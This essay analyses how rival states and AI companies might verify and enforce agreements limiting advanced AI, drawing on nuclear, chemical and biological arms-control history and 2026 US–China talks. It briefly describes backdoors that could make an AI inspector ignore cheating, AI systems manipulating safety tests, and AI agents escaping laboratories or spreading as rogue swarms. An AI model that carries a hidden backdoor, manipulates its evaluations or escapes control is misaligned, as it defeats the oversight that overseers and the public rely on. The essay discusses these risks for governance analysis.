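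If inspection worked, it would remove much of the difference between relations within a country and relations between countries. The rivals would have built a limited Leviathan by agreement, which hardly any states have done. The inspector could miss some violations, as long as the chance of detection was high enough to deter rivals from cheating to win the prize.

Allan Dafoe, who defended the democratic peace against Gartzke, now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind. In *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*, he gives several reasons to doubt that AI systems will cooperate well enough to solve the world's coordination problems. People understand each other partly because they want similar things, whereas AI systems could have very unfamiliar goals. A negotiator would also be unlikely to let the other side inspect the inner workings of its AI. Even if it did, a hidden backdoor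 could make the system behave quite differently in response to a certain trigger, and current methods might not find the backdoor.

Backdoors matter a great deal when the required detection rate is high. Suppose an AI inspector would catch 99 percent of violations, but there is a 10 percent chance that one side has secretly tampered with it so that it ignores that side's cheating. The chance of detection is then 0.9 × 0.99, or 89 percent. That is more than enough when the prize is 10 points but too low when it is 1,000, where the chance of tampering would have to be about 4 percent or less.

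Timing is also a problem. An AI system that both superpowers would trust with their security may have to be nearly as advanced as the systems the agreement is supposed to limit. If so, it could help keep the peace only after the most dangerous part of the race. Simpler AI tools could help earlier, for example by searching satellite images for undeclared data centres, but a cheating government could use similar tools to hide them.

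An agreement that holds may not be good for everyone. Dafoe points out that better cooperation benefits the participants and may harm those they leave out. Two governments with a perfectly enforceable agreement could use it to divide the benefits of AI between themselves. Other countries, or the two governments' own citizens, might have no way to undo it.

### Building AI is not an attack

Pinker's game is about violence, and an AI race differs from violence in ways that change the payoffs. An invasion harms people at once and most governments recognise it as wrong, whereas a company that trains a new model may harm nobody for years, if ever. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The norm against conquest, however strong, doesn't apply to training a model, which involves neither crossing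 a border nor seizing territory that could be given back.

This makes punishment less believable. In the calculations so far, a cheat who is caught gets −50 points a year. If the victim's only response is to start racing too, and the cheat gets 0 points instead, the detection rate needed to keep the parties honest is 50 percent for a prize of 10 points and 99.5 percent for a prize of 1,000. Better inspections would achieve little unless the parties also agreed on how to respond to a violation.

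AI also brings large benefits, while an attack brings the victim only harm. A country that stops developing AI may give up new medicines and faster growth, whereas one that stays at peace gives up the chance of plunder. Restraint is therefore a greater sacrifice for AI than for war, and greater still if other countries don't join in. Dafoe recalls that Japan deliberately limited its technology for centuries, until American steam warships arrived in 1853 and forced it to open to trade. Within 15 years Japan was rushing to catch up. An agreement that restricts only the most dangerous systems would require a smaller sacrifice. But the parties would have to agree on which systems are too dangerous, and a general-purpose system can have both safe and dangerous uses.

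Some of the differences make an agreement on AI easier to keep than a peace. A missile arrives within half an hour, while training an advanced model takes weeks or months and building its data centre takes longer, so a government that receives a worrying report usually has time to check it. A mistaken accusation wastes money and time, whereas a false missile alarm could lead to the destruction of a city. People who fear what AI might do also have a reason to want limits on their own side's projects, whereas few generals have feared that their own army would turn on them if it won.

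The other important difference is that an agreement on AI has more participants, so there are more chances for someone to cheat. Armies answer to governments, but private companies build most of the leading AI systems, and they compete with each other as well as with foreign ones. If ten developers each have a 3 percent chance of breaking the rules in a given year, the chance that all ten keep them is about 74 percent. A government will be reluctant to punish its own companies if it sees them as competing on its behalf. A rival government that sees a violation go unpunished can't easily tell whether the company acted alone.

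## How well have rivals governed dangerous technologies by agreement?

Rivals have faced hidden programmes, fear of cheating and doubtful punishment before, and they have still made agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The results differ widely. (The dates are those when each treaty was in force.)

| Agreement | What it limited | Checks | Cost of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
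| Baruch Plan (proposed 1946) | All national work on atomic weapons | International ownership of mines and plants | Punishment that no state could veto | Never adopted |
| New START (2011–2026) | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, data exchanges, inspections | The other side could stop cooperating | Lapsed without a successor |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (from 1970) | Nuclear weapons for all members but five | Audits of nuclear material | Sanctions, sometimes air strikes | Nine nuclear-armed states |
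| Biological Weapons Convention (from 1975) | All biological weapons | No inspections | Almost nothing | Vast secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (from 1997) | All chemical weapons | Inspections of stockpiles and factories | Sanctions, sometimes missile strikes | Declared stockpiles destroyed, some later attacks |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. Bernard Baruch, the American representative at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The idea came from a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They reasoned that if countries ran their own plants, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. If the authority alone could run such plants, any other plant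 would be a violation, and inspectors would just have to find it.

Baruch added that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The Soviet Union objected, but the two sides also disagreed about who should make concessions first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own work while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet counterproposal, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone had agreed on checks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so better wording on the veto would probably not have changed his mind. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb three years after the talks failed.

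### Limits on nuclear arsenals

Later negotiators aimed lower, but inspections remained an obstacle. In 1963 the superpowers discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev offered three. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Each government was deciding how much doubt it would accept, and inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty the superpowers signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

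According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), when the superpowers limited their missiles in the early 1970s, they checked compliance with satellites and other intelligence tools instead of inspectors. This worked because missile silos are large and don't move. The superpowers only allowed inspectors under the missile treaty of 1987, after which Americans watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for two decades.

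New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. It promised to keep to the limits anyway, and American officials reported no large breach. The limits outlasted the inspections by several years, probably because satellites could still reveal a big build-up and neither side wanted to start one soon.

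New START expired on 5 February 2026. Donald Trump rejected Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing its limits, and the US government called for a new agreement that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

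### Stopping the spread of the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audit members' nuclear material. They aim to notice if highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. For a long time they looked only at what countries declared. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and the inspectors learned of it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Many countries have since agreed to let the agency look for undeclared work too.

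John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but so is American pressure. In the 1970s the United States made South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for protection, give up their weapons programmes. North Korea had no such protector to lose when it left the treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb three years later.

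The treaty is now under strain. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants later that month. Iran then restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. The five recognised nuclear powers promised in the treaty to pursue disarmament, but the Arms Control Association says all five are improving their arsenals and some are expanding them.

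### Two bans, one with inspectors

A country that suspects a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing the convention, the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme to tens of thousands of employees, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the real cause but could not prove it. The best evidence came ten years later from a defector, the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik. Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

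Negotiators spent years on an inspection plan, which the United States rejected in 2001. Daley attributes part of the difficulty to the technology, citing the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them in front of inspectors. They declared about 72,000 tonnes and had destroyed all of it by July 2023, though Russia and the United States both missed the deadline by years. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid part of its programme and later used sarin and chlorine again. The United States fired missiles at Syria in response in 2017 and 2018. When Russian agents poisoned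 the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent in England in 2018, Western countries expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions but took no military action.

The chemical convention also lets every member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, and that country may not refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever used this right. One likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite an inspection in return.

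### What made the difference

The chemical and biological bans differ in their inspections and in the military value of the weapons they prohibit. Chemical weapons are of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits, and the superpowers had nuclear weapons and increasingly accurate conventional ones as substitutes. In 1985, twelve years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the American Congress ordered the destruction of most of the country's chemical stockpile. The United States had also given up biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, but Soviet leaders valued them more and suspected the Americans of continuing in secret. Nothing can replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent, and the countries that rely on them have never accepted a ban, though they have agreed to limit their numbers.

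The number of members explains much less. Nearly every country has joined the bans on biological and chemical weapons, yet the two bans had opposite results. New START had only two parties and still lapsed.

These cases also have a selection problem, because countries choose which treaties to sign. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that countries mostly keep their treaties because they sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. The chemical ban partly fits this, as do the many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that never had the means or the wish to build a bomb. The biological ban has a different selection problem. When nobody checks compliance, a country that means to cheat loses nothing by signing, so a signature is poor evidence of what a country will do. Strict checks make a signature more informative but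 also make countries less willing to sign.

Rivals sometimes give up weapons they value. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, including some of its newest. That was more than twice as many as the United States destroyed. But both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons that could hit the same targets.

Advanced AI looks more like nuclear weapons than chemical ones on these points, because governments expect it to be very valuable and have no substitute for it. But a speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a discussion published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that, unlike a nuclear weapon, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. Governments that believed this would have little use for superintelligence, but few seem to believe it so far.

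### Checking an agreement on AI

Most proposals start with hardware because software is hard to monitor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, gives this reason in the *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty. Under the full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train a model, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research.

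AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* compares computing power to uranium because chips can be traced and counted and come from very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all of those chips. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and so how close it is to a weapon, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or a weather-forecasting model.

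*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides policing an AI agreement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, making sure all new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites. Its starting principle, which resembles Acheson and Lilienthal's, is that any group of chips big enough to break the agreement has to be under control. A large undeclared cluster is therefore a violation whatever it is computing.

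Declared sites are the easiest to verify. Inspectors could install cameras and power meters, and chips could keep tamper-evident records of their work. A developer would hand over the record of a training run, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces of it to see whether they got the same results. They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a share f of the chips is doing forbidden work and inspectors examine n chips, the chance of finding at least one that is doing so is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When that share is 1 percent, a sample of 300 gives a 95 percent chance, whether the site has ten thousand chips or a million. This assumes that examining a chip reveals what it has been doing, so the records have to be hard to forge.

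Recent studies find that some of these methods are ready or could be soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. It also cites a finding that the most demanding audits, which are meant to detect active deception and include taking sample chips apart, are not yet feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data centre could be ready in less than two years. The precedent is the Americans' gate monitoring at Votkinsk.

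*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a new and much less intrusive way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres. A cheat can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. However, the method locates only chips that take part, and a smuggler would leave a stolen chip disconnected.

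### What would escape

Hidden chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It matched only 15 percent to specific buildings. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could surely do better. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

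Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 of them could do the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, in about two months. Today's best models take far more computation, so a site this small couldn't train one in any reasonable time with current methods.

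Better algorithms would make an AI agreement harder to verify by reducing the number of chips a model needs. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 10,000 in a little over two years. MIRI considers the checks in its draft technically sufficient if countries adopted them now, but warns that advances in AI would weaken them. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the required computation shrinks.

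That is why the draft also restricts research. Scher, who works at MIRI, guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the tenfold saving would take at least 22 years instead of two. This calculation is very rough, and the saving would come much sooner if AI systems took over the research, since a secret project could copy them instead of hiring people.

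Research is also much harder to detect than a data centre. According to a study that Scher cites, developers had found about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to test its ideas properly.

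Human sources may be the best hope of detecting a small secret project, as they were in the Soviet case. Scher lists 28 ways to check research limits and ranks whistleblowers first among those for finding covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is one model. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion. Scher adds that an offer of asylum might have to cover the informant's family.

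People rarely came forward from the Soviet biological weapons programme without such help. Suppose that 10,000 people knew the programme's purpose between 1975 and Pasechnik's defection in 1989. That is one such defection in 140,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 100 staff would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposure each year. To raise that chance to 95 percent, about the level needed to deter cheating for a very valuable prize, each of the 100 would need a 3 percent chance of reporting the project. Rewards and a safe way out might achieve that in a fairly open society, but probably not in a closely guarded military project.

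A laboratory could also break the spirit of an agreement without training a new model, by using one it already had to do AI research in a declared data centre and releasing nothing to the public. To detect this, inspectors would have to know what the model was working on, which is among the things a laboratory most wants to keep secret. Reasoning models can also gain abilities by computing for longer before they answer, so Daley considers the size of training runs a useful warning sign for now but not a permanent one.

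### Inspecting a rival without trusting it

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that reveals cheating also reveals weaknesses. Daley applies this to AI and describes a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. The agreement's opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis software may not help, because a program that finds forbidden training runs in a rival's records can also reveal how fast the rival's laboratories are moving.

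Opponents of a nuclear test ban also treated a possible but difficult way of cheating as proof that no ban could be verified. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. Scientists from many countries then spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect explosions before diplomats used their work in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley wants American and Chinese experts to start similar joint tests now, on a much shorter timetable. He also wants inspection systems that reveal only whether a country is complying and let the inspected side check what information leaves the building. It is still unknown whether such a system would work against a hostile state.

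Daley suggests a modest first agreement in which both countries would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, with no cap on what they build. He thinks this could appeal to both only if neither expects a small lead to last.

Wagman, a former chair of Israel's authority against money laundering, proposes a stronger agreement that still doesn't depend on trust. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems doing much more AI research on their own or trying to manipulate safety tests. If the signs appeared and safeguards could not keep up, both would slow or pause certain kinds of development. Wagman accepts that perfect checks are impossible and aims only to make cheating risky and expensive enough that keeping the agreement is the sensible choice.

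It is easier to agree on when to slow AI development than on a permanent limit to its speed, but some warning signs are much harder for a rival to check than others. A rival could see a sharp increase in chips or power use from outside, but only the laboratory knows what share of its research AI does on its own and whether there have been attempts to manipulate tests. The second part of Martin and Kelly's proposal faces the same difficulty because it relies on outsiders to verify and audit restraint. Their case is strong for data centres but much weaker for what a company does with a model it has already trained.

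Punishing cheaters may be even harder. Wagman also worked for the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that combats money laundering but cannot fine anyone. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat those countries as risky. This often works on small countries that need foreign banks, but the task force has never listed the United States or China. Governments also responded unevenly to chemical attacks, firing missiles at Syria but imposing sanctions on Russia.

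If the United States or China broke an agreement on AI, the other would therefore have to impose most of the penalties. Daley suggests a fixed series of responses, from extra inspections to the loss of market access. These would have to come while the forbidden training was still under way, because although inspectors can watch a country burn its nerve gas, they can never be sure that every copy of a model is gone once someone has copied it.

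## What have companies and governments agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China have not agreed to any limit on AI development, so there is nothing yet to inspect. But in 2026 rival AI companies made public promises about safety, and the two governments began regular talks on the risks. These events are a first, small test of how well rivals can cooperate on AI.

### What the companies have promised

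In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could advance too quickly for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown, which do not yet exist, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

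They also explained that nobody slows down alone because every company and country is under intense pressure from competitors. By a rough calculation, a company that is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its rivals' speed loses its lead after L/(1 − s) months. A company with a six-month lead that slowed to half its rivals' speed would lose the lead in a year.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. In a stag hunt, such knowledge makes restraint easier. The signatures are informative because many come from people who direct the research. But signing required little sacrifice, and the most prominent signatories work for American companies, so their views give the US government no evidence of what Chinese developers would do.

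Amodei went further on 12 September, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the dangers of AI. He called for an immediate slowdown and said he feared that a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down, as did Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic.

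The most concrete promise came from Amodei, who committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, whether or not its competitors did the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Evaluators inside a laboratory could notice what satellites and chip counts would miss, such as a company using an unreleased model to do AI research. They would be a little like the Americans stationed at the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, except that each company invites its own inspectors and no treaty obliges it to keep them.

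OpenAI also said in August that it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. By September it had put off its stock-market listing for the year while it continued its safety work. Costly steps like these are better evidence of restraint than signing an agreement, although a company can have several reasons for delaying a listing.

Later events are less encouraging. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed the researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, giving evaluators badges and laptops will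 not help them much if employees are unsure what they may share with evaluators.

There is also no clear sign of a slowdown. OpenAI announced a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The same month, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of the tasks AI can complete, most of them in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. The companies may have trained these models before September, and they might have moved faster without the promises. But they have not agreed on how to measure pace, so nobody can tell whether one of them has broken its promise.

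Competitors that jointly agree to hold back their products may also be breaking antitrust law, which exists to prevent cartels. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety, and that is true of steps a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators. A shared speed limit may require one, and Amodei wants the US government to help the companies coordinate on such a limit. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei's plan would concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic. A limit that slows every company equally does tend to keep the leaders ahead.

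### Governments can compel their companies

The US government has also restricted the release of AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A presidential order that month had described a "voluntary framework" in which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

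The companies therefore already have a Leviathan above them. A government that can take a leading model off the market could also enforce a speed limit that competitors would not trust each other to keep. But it could do so selectively or in secret. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, the public could not learn how the testing framework worked. Secrecy would also be a problem in an international agreement. If the United States withdrew a model after a secret review, China could not tell whether the Americans had judged it too dangerous to use or were keeping it for themselves.

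Congress is considering more formal powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would turn two of Amodei's ideas into law by putting government evaluators inside AI companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. None of the three has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Amodei thinks a rogue swarm may become possible sooner than that.

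China has similar power over its own developers, which since 2023 have had to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. Both governments could therefore hold their companies to an agreement, but nobody can make either government want one. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying in September that he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Justice Department as the main guardrail. No outside authority can overrule him or Xi Jinping if either decides to allow the release of a dangerous model.

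### What Amodei would ask of China

Amodei's essay also describes several levels of agreement with "authoritarian governments". He thinks the most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as helping to make biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves.

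This order makes sense because governments would give up almost nothing at the first level. Neither government wants a terrorist to have a biological weapon. A ban on dangerous uses by the public would also be relatively easy to check, because outsiders can test how a released model responds. However, they could not see what a government did with a private copy.

Amodei argues that slowing AI progress from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is only partly right, because satellites could count missile silos but can't measure how fast a laboratory's AI is improving itself. A small hidden lead in AI might also grow, whereas a few hidden missiles mattered little when each side had thousands.

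The speed limit would also favour the country that is ahead. If the United States has a six-month lead and both countries halve their speed, China needs a year to reach the current US level. Salib expects China to reject this kind of deal. Anthropic has made the deal even less attractive by asking the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.

### The Washington summit

The US and Chinese governments started with an easier goal, which was to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting powerful models. At the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to do this, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). He added that it was of the utmost importance for the United States to keep its lead.

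Chinese and US officials held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of regular trade negotiations, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which was to meet again by November, and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement also included an incident channel and a November dialogue. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

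If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began breaking into Chinese computer networks, China might mistake it for an attack. A quick warning through an incident channel could prevent that dangerous mistake, but it would also reveal an embarrassing security failure and something about what the model can do, so a government might delay it. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union told the world nothing until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. Within months, governments had negotiated a convention that requires its members to report such accidents promptly and lists what they must report.

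The AI channel has no such published rules. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a warning would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements still had not explained by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

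A channel also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The new channel will be most valuable in a crisis like that, when a government is also most tempted to refuse to talk as a show of displeasure.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Bessent expected more from the next meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen. In a speech nine days earlier, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a step towards Amodei's second level, though it would not oblige either country to adopt the other's practices.

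Trump told NBC after the meeting that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article also quotes Trump as saying the same day that he would not allow strong regulation to control and suppress superintelligence. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention guardrails.

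The next day Bessent announced an understanding about military AI, which he considered one of the trip's main achievements. As reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might cover only the start of a war. Neither rule appears in Xinhua's account, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

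The accounts of the two summits compare as follows:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| AI dialogue (September) | To meet by November | Scheduled for November |
| Guardrails (November) | "Minimum" ones, undefined | Not mentioned, though Xi called for coordination on safety risks |
| Military AI (November) | Humans involved, at least in major actions | Not mentioned, though Xi wanted AI under human control |

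The US and Chinese governments use different names for the technology. According to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call it "super intelligence". But in Xinhua's Chinese-language report on Shenzhen, only Trump uses that term, and Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence.

The line's absence from China's official summary weakens the understanding, because China could later deny having accepted it without contradicting anything it has published. The omission does not prove that China disagreed, since such summaries leave out a great deal. An earlier promise, made by Xi and Joe Biden in November 2024, was firmer because both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting. The two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

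Neither promise is easy to check, because countries won't let a rival's inspectors into their command centres. Countries may keep the promises anyway, since few generals want a machine to start a war without their approval. But in a crisis, a country would be tempted to break them if it believed that its rival's AI could act within seconds and that waiting for a human would mean losing. A human could also be involved only in name. Petrov had minutes to judge the false alarm of 1983, but an officer who has to approve a decision in seconds may have no time to question it.

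### Chip controls and trade

On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The best chip China can buy with a licence is still Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called the company's second-tier AI chip. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as they tried to build their own supply.

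Xi met Trump anyway, whereas China had walked out of climate talks in 2022. The Shenzhen meeting is therefore some evidence that the two governments can keep talking under strain. The evidence is not strong, because the talks required little of either side and Xi had other reasons to attend, such as tariffs and his role as host of the Asia-Pacific summit. Xi also warned Trump that American conduct over Taiwan could still seriously disrupt the relationship.

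The chip controls and the talks can also work against each other in the longer run. If China replaces its foreign suppliers with its own factories, it will be harder for the United States to count China's chips, which would weaken most plans for checking an AI agreement.

The first AI dialogue took place within the trade negotiations, so the two may succeed or fail together. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapsed, the AI talks might stop as well. But the link could also help, since a government could make concessions on AI in return for lower tariffs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to deal with the tariff cuts and the truce.

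### Wider forums

Other countries have mostly issued declarations. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a statement on the risks of advanced AI. At a follow-up summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. Several missed the deadline and faced no penalty. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at the next summit, in Paris in 2025.

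The United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence, which might narrow their disagreement about how dangerous AI is, but it cannot tell them what to do. A Council of Europe treaty on AI, opened for signature in 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, although they don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, which matter most between rivals.

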